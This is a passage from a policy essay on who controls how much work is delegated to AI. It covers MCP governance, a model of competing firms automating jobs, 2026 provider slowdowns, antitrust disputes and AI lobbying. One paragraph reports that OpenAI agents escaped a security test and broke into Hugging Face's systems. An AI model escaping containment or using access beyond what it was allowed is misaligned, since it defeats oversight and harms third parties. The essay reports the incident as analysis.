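Gamba and colleagues' main finding is that users' results can improve while their collective power to challenge the rules declines, and spam is the clearest case. They call the underlying process *depoliticization*. A question on which people's interests conflict, such as which emails should be delivered, becomes a technical matter for a company or an expert body to settle, so someone who objects must first persuade others that there was a choice to make.

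They identify three conditions that allow people to keep challenging such choices. Outsiders must be able to gather the relevant knowledge without the platform's help. They also need infrastructure that the platform doesn't control, where they can use that knowledge. And the bodies that set the rules must give people a formal way to challenge them.

| | Outsiders can gather the knowledge | They have independent infrastructure | They have a formal way to object |
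|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes | Yes on Firefox, much less on Chrome | Yes for the volunteer lists, no for Chrome's standards |
| Recommender systems | No | No | No |
| Robo-advisers | In part, because of regulation | No | Yes, through regulators |
| Spam filters | Not since filtering moved to private data | Yes, but it is no longer enough | Not since large providers took over |

Ad blockers provide the strongest evidence for the second condition. The same volunteers maintain the same lists for both browsers, yet uBlock Origin has its full capabilities only on Firefox, so the difference must come from the browser. The other comparisons are weaker evidence because spam filters and robo-advisers differ in many ways besides these conditions.

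Regulators gained some lasting influence over robo-advisers, but companies could partly work around it. EU rules forced firms to disclose how they assess clients' attitudes to risk, but firms kept much of their discretion because they still worded the questionnaires and chose the default funds. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, then withdrew the plan in 2025 after the industry objected.

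### What the Model Context Protocol settles

Gamba and colleagues think AI agents are now following the same path, and that the important choices lie in a standard called the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP). If the office worker asks an agent to collect last month's sales figures and email a summary to her manager, the agent has to find out what the company's database can do, request the figures and prove that it is allowed to have them. MCP is a common set of rules for these exchanges. The database runs a program called a server, which lists the actions it offers, and the agent's software connects to it as a client.

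Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large companies adopted it within months. By December 2025, the project counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification and its default settings determine what counts as a tool an agent may use, which data the agent may pass on and whose permission it needs.

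One recent addition shows how a specification can affect people who never read it. A post listed by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, describes a system that lets companies centrally control which online software their agents can reach, with "no per-user consent required". An employer may have good reasons to want this, since staff who approve each connection themselves may approve a malicious one. But it also moves a decision about delegation from the employee to the employer, through what looks like a detail of the login procedure.

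The standard doesn't require the office worker's employer to use agents, and it doesn't set her deadline. It affects how easily an agent can do the work and who can stop the agent, so it influences users' options more than how much they end up delegating.

### Who governs the protocol

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, set up the new body with eight top-level members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most are providers, but Bloomberg and the payments company Block are closer to large adopters.

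Each platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board, according to the foundation's *Members* page. Dues are 350,000 dollars, or 370,000 if the company doesn't already belong to the Linux Foundation, and all eight places are taken. Gold members pay 200,000 dollars or more and elect someone to a shared seat. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that an executive from Shopify took that seat in January. Smaller companies can join as silver members for between 5,000 and 95,000 dollars and can nominate people to committees.

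The Agentic AI Foundation offers no membership to individuals. A consumer group could join for free as an associate member if the foundation approved it as a nonprofit. It could then take part in events and technical work, but associates have no vote and no seat on the board. In 2026 the foundation took in the MLOps Community "as our user community", but that group's members build and run machine-learning systems for a living, so they are users in a different sense from office workers.

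The board controls the budget, the recruitment of members and the admission of new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction. Gamba and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the level of membership decides the outcome of proposals to change the specification. The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol reserve no seats for companies, and people keep their positions if they change jobs. Six core maintainers and two lead maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and they record their decisions and discussions.

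These rules still leave power with very few people. The lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint and remove core maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, and two thirds of the core maintainers must then approve those changes. Lead maintainers hold the role for life, according to the Model Context Protocol's description of its positions. Several maintainers also work for companies on the board. David Soria Parra, a lead maintainer, and Paul Carleton, a core maintainer, work at Anthropic. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer and also sits on the board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page. The formal separation may protect a maintainer who disagrees with her employer, but it doesn't add anyone to represent the people whose work or data the agents handle.

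The foundation's technical committee reviews new projects and has one member from each platinum company. Agentic AI Foundation records list Anthropic's member as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, and Nalley describes working groups on subjects such as privacy and regulation that members at every level can join. Outsiders can suggest changes, but they have no formal way to appeal against a decision on the grounds that it harms users.

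Other standards bodies have gone further without giving consumers control. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design, directs that protocols should favour end users when interests conflict. The World Wide Web Consortium's design principles rank users' interests above those of website authors and browser makers. Gamba and colleagues want AI agents to owe a duty to their users, and they want records of the agents' actions that outsiders could check.

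They consider the timing important. EasyList ran for five years before the paid exceptions began, and the spam blocklists ran for eight before the large companies' forum appeared. MCP passed to a body run by its largest corporate users about a year after its release, without a comparable period of community control first. EU technical standards that would cover agents are not due until 2027. But MCP is still changing quickly. A July 2026 revision removed a basic feature that many existing servers relied on, so its designers are evidently still willing to undo earlier choices.

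### Whether openness and switching are enough

Anyone may copy MCP's specification, alter it and run their own clients and servers. A common standard can also make it easier to leave a provider. If a company's sales database works with Claude, ChatGPT and a free open-source agent, the company can switch between them without rebuilding the connection. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on an extension that lets developers build an interactive tool once and use it in both companies' chatbots. In the setter model, such compatibility strengthens rival offers and so weakens each provider's control over what users can choose.

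Gamba and colleagues reply that most people use agents that run on a provider's computers, and that the provider decides which servers those agents may contact. The freedom to run one's own agent mainly helps people with technical skill. Users also can't avoid the protocol by switching between big providers, because they all use it. Competition may bring users better prices or more capable models but leave the rules on consent unchanged.

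They also point out that a person who moves from Chrome to Firefox gets her ad blocker back without changing the rules for anyone who stays. That is true of one person, but if tens of millions had left, Google would have had a strong commercial reason to reconsider. Most Chrome users may not care much about ad blocking, in which case Google's decision was compatible with what they wanted. They may also not have known about the change, or have found it too much trouble to move their passwords and bookmarks. Knowing how many people stayed isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

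A more serious objection is that central control sometimes works better. Large email providers probably could not have built effective filters without data from many inboxes. Central maintainers can also fix security problems for everyone. Nalley describes how attackers can trick users into giving an MCP agent access it shouldn't have, and few users could guard against that alone. Gamba and colleagues accept that spam filters improved but say they can't tell from their cases whether the improvement required people to lose their say over the rules. A large provider could, for instance, keep its filter private and still let senders appeal to an independent body. Gamba and colleagues also concede that giving users more power can be dangerous, as when someone wants an agent to help plan an attack.

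Their evidence is also limited because they selected the four cases themselves. They wanted cases that had developed differently, and they include one in which users kept some control. But they also judged how much power to object remained in each case, and they say that their chart of its rise and fall is not a measurement. Four technologies are too few to show how often companies close off users' options, especially when all four come from Europe and the United States. The standards behind the web and the internet would make a useful comparison, because large companies depend on them and the bodies responsible for them have promised to put users first.

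### Would users choose differently?

The second test for AI was whether users would choose differently if they had different options. Zhu and colleagues' negotiation experiment comes close to answering this, because the researchers set the options by giving players only one kind of AI help in each game. Players often used the Delegate when they had no other help, but more of them said afterwards that they would rather have the Advisor. Many may therefore have delegated only because the Advisor wasn't available.

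The robo-advisers also suggest that whoever sets the options influences what users do, since a default affected people's savings even though they were free to change it. But many of the Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots sought one out anyway, which defaults and bundling can't explain.

The answer therefore depends on what happens when a user refuses. Someone who opens a chatbot to improve an email has a good fallback, since she can close it and write the email herself. Under the setter model, the provider has little power over her, and her use of AI probably reflects what she wants. The office worker who refuses misses a deadline, and a customer whose bank has replaced its telephone staff with an AI agent may have no fallback. In these cases, the people who set the options have much more control over how much is delegated to AI, and they are more often employers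 and other large adopters than the companies that build the models.

We don't yet know how much providers increase delegation by switching a function on for everyone. Software companies routinely test new features on random groups of customers, so some providers may already have the answer, but they have little reason to publish it.

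## Whether a few firms would hold back more than many

A large company usually suffers more from the harm it causes than a small user does, so it might have more reason to limit delegation. In Olson's terms, an organisation that bears a big enough share of the damage will hold back even if nobody else does. Whether this happens depends on which harms reach the company, and these differ between employers that adopt AI and the providers that sell it to them.

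### Employees are also customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a harm that employers do feel. A company that replaces staff with AI keeps everything it saves in wages. But the people it lays off have less to spend, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other companies.

In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks, α, to automate. Every automated task saves the firm s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI, and lowers total spending on all the firms' products by l. Automation also gets harder as it goes on, because firms start with the tasks that suit AI best, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. If ᾱ is the average share automated across all the firms, automation changes a firm's profit per task by

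sα − lᾱ − (k/2)α²

A firm's own decision makes up only 1/N of the average, so one more automated task costs it l/N in lost sales. It stops when this loss and the growing difficulty together use up the saving, which happens at

α = (s − l/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

α = (s − l)/k

Suppose a person costs 1 per task and AI does the same task for 0.3, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay through new work or benefits, losing the other 70 percent. Each automated task then removes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of spending, which is l. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these values as an illustration, and k is 1 here. If the firms decided together, they would automate 35 percent of their tasks. A firm with no competitors would do the same, because it would bear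 all the lost sales itself. Two competing firms would automate 52.5 percent, four would automate 61.25 percent, and a very large number would automate about 70 percent.

The extra automation also hurts the firms' owners. At 35 percent automation, each firm's profit rises by about 0.061 per task. With four competing firms the gain is only 0.027, and with very many it disappears, even though twice as many people have lost their jobs.

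Firms can't avoid this just by understanding it. A rival's layoffs reduce a firm's sales, but they don't change what the firm gains by automating one more of its own tasks, so its best choice is the same whatever the others do. The 1,000 small users in the earlier commons example had the same problem.

### How much the model leaves out

The model covers one industry over one period, with fixed wages and owners who spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions. If AI produces more per task than a person does, firms automate even more because each hopes to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when they all do it. Falling wages make automation less attractive but leave a gap between what each firm wants and what would be best for all of them. The gap narrows if owners spend some of their profits on the firms'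 products or share them with staff, but new firms entering the market don't close it.

The result reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, since each layoff then creates spending and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is less likely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting income losses. They acknowledge that AI layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough for the predicted fall in profits to show up. They would look for it first in fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once.

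Whether fewer firms would hold back more depends mostly on the assumption about where workers spend their money. People might spend half their income in one large part of the economy, but a part that large contains thousands of employers, and a single company rarely sells its own staff much of what they buy. An employer can therefore dominate its market and still lose very little in sales when it cuts jobs, because most of the lost spending would have gone to other industries. Suppose a company has no competitors in its market but receives only 2 percent of workers' spending. It then loses 0.014 in sales for each job it cuts, so it automates 68.6 percent of its tasks, almost as many as a firm in a crowded market would.

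### Harm that no firm feels

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count lost wages and lost sales. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might appear in neither. To include it, suppose that each automated task also does harm h, for example by slightly weakening the political position of people whose labour a government used to need. The best share of tasks to automate is then

α = (s − l − h)/k

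With h at 0.2, this is 15 percent. But no firm changes what it does, because h doesn't affect its revenue.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks they automate | Points above the firms' joint optimum (35%) | Points above the optimum that includes h (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 61.25% | 26.25 | 46.25 |
| Very many | 70% | 35 | 55 |

The excess in the last column is

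l(1 − 1/N)/k + h/k

and N appears only in the first part. If very many firms merged into one, 35 of the 55 excess points would go and 20 would remain. Having fewer firms cures only the harms that firms feel. The tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour would also leave those 20 points unless the government added h to it. They find something similar when they imagine a planner who values workers' incomes as well as profits. The planner wants less automation than a single firm would choose, by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of firms.

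The 0.2 is invented, and h probably varies as much between tasks as the harm d did in the commons example. Some of h could also become a cost to firms. If a court makes a company pay for the damage its AI causes, the company has a reason to prevent that damage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that liability can't ensure safety by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees, because the incentives are misaligned. Liability is especially poorly suited to lost influence. The office worker could sue over an error that cost her money, but she could hardly sue because her government had come to need her less.

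### A monopoly's higher price

A dominant seller may reduce the use of a harmful product even if it does not care about the harm, as the economist James Buchanan argued in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). A monopoly charges more than competing firms would, so people buy less of the product. The higher price partly achieves what a tax on the harm would, so a government that adds the full tax may reduce use too far.

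In AI, the seller is the provider, but N in the layoff model is the number of adopters. Suppose a single provider supplies a very large number of adopters and adds a markup m to the cost of each automated task. The adopters' saving on each automated task falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − m, and the share of tasks they automate falls by the same amount. Averaged over all tasks, the provider earns m(0.7 − m) per task, which is highest when m is 0.35. Adopters then automate 35 percent of their tasks, half as many as they would without the markup.

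This matches the adopters' joint optimum only by coincidence. If l were 0.1 instead of 0.35, the best share would be 60 percent, and the provider's price would prevent a lot of useful automation. If l stayed at 0.35 and h were 0.2, the provider would still sell 20 percentage points too much automation.

The restraint also depends on the provider's market power. If three equal providers each chose how much to sell, given what the other two sold, adopters would automate 52.5 percent. Even a monopoly would sell up to 70 percent if it could charge each adopter what each task was worth. Providers earn more when customers delegate more, and they hold back here only because it is hard to charge everyone the right price. Since the price of AI has been falling, this restraint probably limited delegation only weakly in 2026.

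If providers were going to hold back on purpose, they would need another motive.

### When providers paused alone

During 2026 several providers slowed down or said the industry should. They were mostly discussing how fast to build more capable models, which is a different question from how much work customers delegate. But customers can delegate more to a more capable model, and the providers' behaviour is the best available evidence on whether a few large competitors can restrain themselves.

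In February, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It later raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that other companies would join and somebody would verify (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". Making it commits Anthropic to little if the other companies are unlikely to accept.

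In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI didn't wait for an agreement with its rivals. But its own agents had caused the breach, and it could have lost customers and faced lawsuits after another one, so this kind of harm also falls on the company responsible.

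Later that month, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to Fortune (2026), they also said that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories had seen the competition from the inside and described it as a commons problem, but they didn't speak for the executives who set the companies' schedules.

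Amodei (2026) made the argument as a chief executive on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two needed other companies or governments, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

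The largest unilateral step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

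Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. But Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. That doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because a widely used stock index was adding the company at the end of that day and index funds had to buy its shares.

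Anthropic had probably sacrificed more earlier in the year. Amodei later wrote that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with a few large rivals can evidently decide to wait. But in both cases Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to wait. A stolen model would help its competitors, and a model that enabled a serious attack would damage its reputation.

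### Why agreements leak

The layoff model can also show what happens when some firms agree to hold back and others don't. If M of the N firms choose the share that is best for the M of them, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that each member automates

α = (s − M × l/N)/k

Suppose three of four employers make such an agreement. They cut automation from 61.25 to 43.75 percent, and each one's profit from automation rises from 0.027 to 0.042 per task. The fourth employer stays at 61.25 percent and gains 0.073, because its rivals' staff still have money to spend. If it joined, all four would automate 35 percent and each would gain 0.061, so the fourth employer earns more by staying out.

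By the same arithmetic, a member of any agreement among more than three firms gains by leaving if the remaining members then choose what suits them best. An agreement of three can barely hold, since a member who left would be neither better nor worse off. Having few firms does help here, because an agreement of three can prevent much of the harm that firms cause one another when there are four firms in total, but almost none when there are a hundred.

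Real companies may do better than this, because they meet repeatedly and can retaliate when one of them breaks a promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for automation. A firm can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI is doing, and by the time it finds out, the rival has already made investments that it won't reverse. Providers have a similar problem because they train models in private. Amodei's embedded evaluators partly address this, because an agreement is easier to keep when someone trustworthy can report who is breaking it.

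Even if every American provider joined, Chinese companies could carry on, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would rather the United States pause AI research unilaterally as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint pause.

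### Antitrust law

In the United States, such an agreement could also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint commitment to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

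A court might find it hard to tell an agreement to automate less from an ordinary cartel. In the layoff model, such an agreement raises employers' profits and prices, as a cartel would, but it also benefits workers. Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would make their work less safe.

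Amodei had seen the difficulty and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman agreed with much of the proposal but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

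On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs cite the exchange about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

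The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They object only to companies doing it together, and they would not mind if the companies asked Congress for regulation or an exemption. On their reading of the law, a provider that wants to slow down can't lawfully protect itself from falling behind its rivals by getting them to promise to slow down too.

Some people think safety work doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered to meet any company with a concern. Guidance from 2014 also lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks. But it doesn't settle whether they can agree on when to release a model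 or how fast to improve it, which is where providers most need commitments from each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation alone may deter companies from cooperating, even where cooperation would clearly do good.

The request for protection met a hostile reception. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Accounts differ on how broad the request was. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin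 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

### Asking for a law instead

A law that limited every company would avoid both problems, because no company could opt out and companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another to obey it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build more powerful AI.

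Critics say a large company would ask for this to gain an advantage over its rivals. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic has already accepted the burden and benefits once the state imposes it on everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says that big companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up could not afford anything similar, though it would also have much less to evaluate.

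The critics disagree about whom the rules would hurt. Sacks expects them to burden small developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that they would cover only frontier companies, which could then write the rules and keep others out. Exempting small developers would address Sacks's objection but not Le Pogam's.

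A company that sincerely fears a race and a company that wants to weaken its competitors would both ask the government for a law that binds everyone. Until such a law passes, only the first has a reason to hold back while its rivals are free to go ahead. Anthropic's delays fit the sincere explanation, although a company might also delay to make its proposals credible. A company can have both motives, and a law's effect on delegation doesn't depend on why its supporters wanted it.

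### Did the others follow?

The third test for AI was whether large actors hold back when others do. In 2026 they followed one another most readily on oversight. OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covered internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court. Amodei says the steps advocated in the accord were similar to his own.

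He also describes a way for good practices to spread without any agreement. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits care about and rivals can easily copy, unlike delaying the next model, which would require a much larger sacrifice.

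Agreement on pace was weaker from the start. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis supported Amodei in September, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He was defending restraint that each company chooses for itself, though Meta still signed the White House accord.

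When Anthropic announced its training delay, the other companies responded with proposals, but none of their statements, as reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), included a matching delay. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was "no path forward without regulation". According to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan, Google had released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Customers who wanted a newer model could therefore get one elsewhere, though the releases don't show that Google took advantage of the delay, because it must have planned them well before Anthropic's announcement.

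When several companies slowed down, they may have been reacting to the same event. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei cited the breach as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, writing that every frontier company should act as if it had been breached itself.

No provider in these disputes stopped selling AI for a kind of work because people were delegating too much of it. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, between Amodei's two essays. It later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, but customers kept the models they had. The companies held back over theft, misuse and loss of control, all of which could hurt them directly. Lost political influence, which is h in the extended model, was not a visible reason.

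Anthropic, a large adopter as well as a provider, has come the closest of any provider to limiting delegation, with a rule about its own work. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The company now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

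The difference between those periods gives a rough idea of how far a few companies will go alone. Anthropic waits for between a sixth and a quarter of the time that it thinks everyone should. A small user in the commons model would not hold back at all, so having few competitors seems to help, but this company still does much less alone than it says would be best for all of them. (The comparison is loose, because Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and may expect to lengthen it.)

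The evidence up to December suggests that the providers have a commons problem of their own, even though there are only a few of them. They may still have a lot of influence over how much people delegate, as Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection implies, but they don't reliably use it to hold back together. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law requiring a waiting period, and Anthropic's own waiting period didn't apply to other providers.

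## What AI companies' lobbying and election money has achieved

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026, although 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to polling that Anthropic (2026) cited in February. One explanation, from Olson's theory, is that a provider, unlike a user, can have enough at stake in one law to justify paying for a whole campaign.

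The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want the state to regulate them because it can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping new competitors out. Licensing rules, for example, let people who already work in an occupation limit how many others may join it. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

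Stigler's point makes it harder to judge whether political money worked, because the industry may have wanted Congress to reject AI regulation while a few large companies wanted it to pass. Judging this requires knowing beforehand which law each company wanted. The dispute over state AI laws is useful because some of the main players took a public position early.

### Lobbying

Between July and September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. These figures, which Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes from the companies' filings, add up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the watchdog group POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year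 earlier. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in lobbying law. The differing definitions are a good reason not to compare the companies too closely, but they hardly explain how the same filings can produce two totals.

Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, about as much as the three filings combined. Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

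These sums are small for the companies. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends about $6 million a year on lobbying. If a law were worth $1 billion to OpenAI, that spending would pay for itself by raising the law's chance of passing by 0.6 percentage points. Lobbying could be a sensible use of money even if it almost always failed, so the spending totals are weak evidence of what it achieves.

Much of the lobbying also has little to do with delegation. Anthropic's filing lists children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's covers cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia had perhaps the most visible success. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how its chief executive lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed, in December 2025, to let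 it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Meta has aimed much of its election money at the states. It planned to put $45 million into a political committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million into another in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* mentions $65 million for two newer committees. This may be the same money, since Meta's two planned contributions add up to exactly that amount.

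### The fight over state laws

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies say it would spare them from following different rules in every state. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but if they are right, preemption would lead businesses to hand more work to AI, and sooner.

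The first big attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Later that year, supporters tried to add preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill and failed again.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws that conflict with them, such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or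 Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

Opponents of state AI laws had mixed results when they fought bills one at a time. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it,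 but he signed it.

Colorado's case has more to do with delegation, because its 2024 AI Act covered systems that make or influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI got much of what it might have hoped for, but because the Justice Department also sued, it is hard to tell how much the company's own efforts contributed.

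Some providers have backed state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks. Anthropic (2026) says it has supported such laws in several states. It also opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

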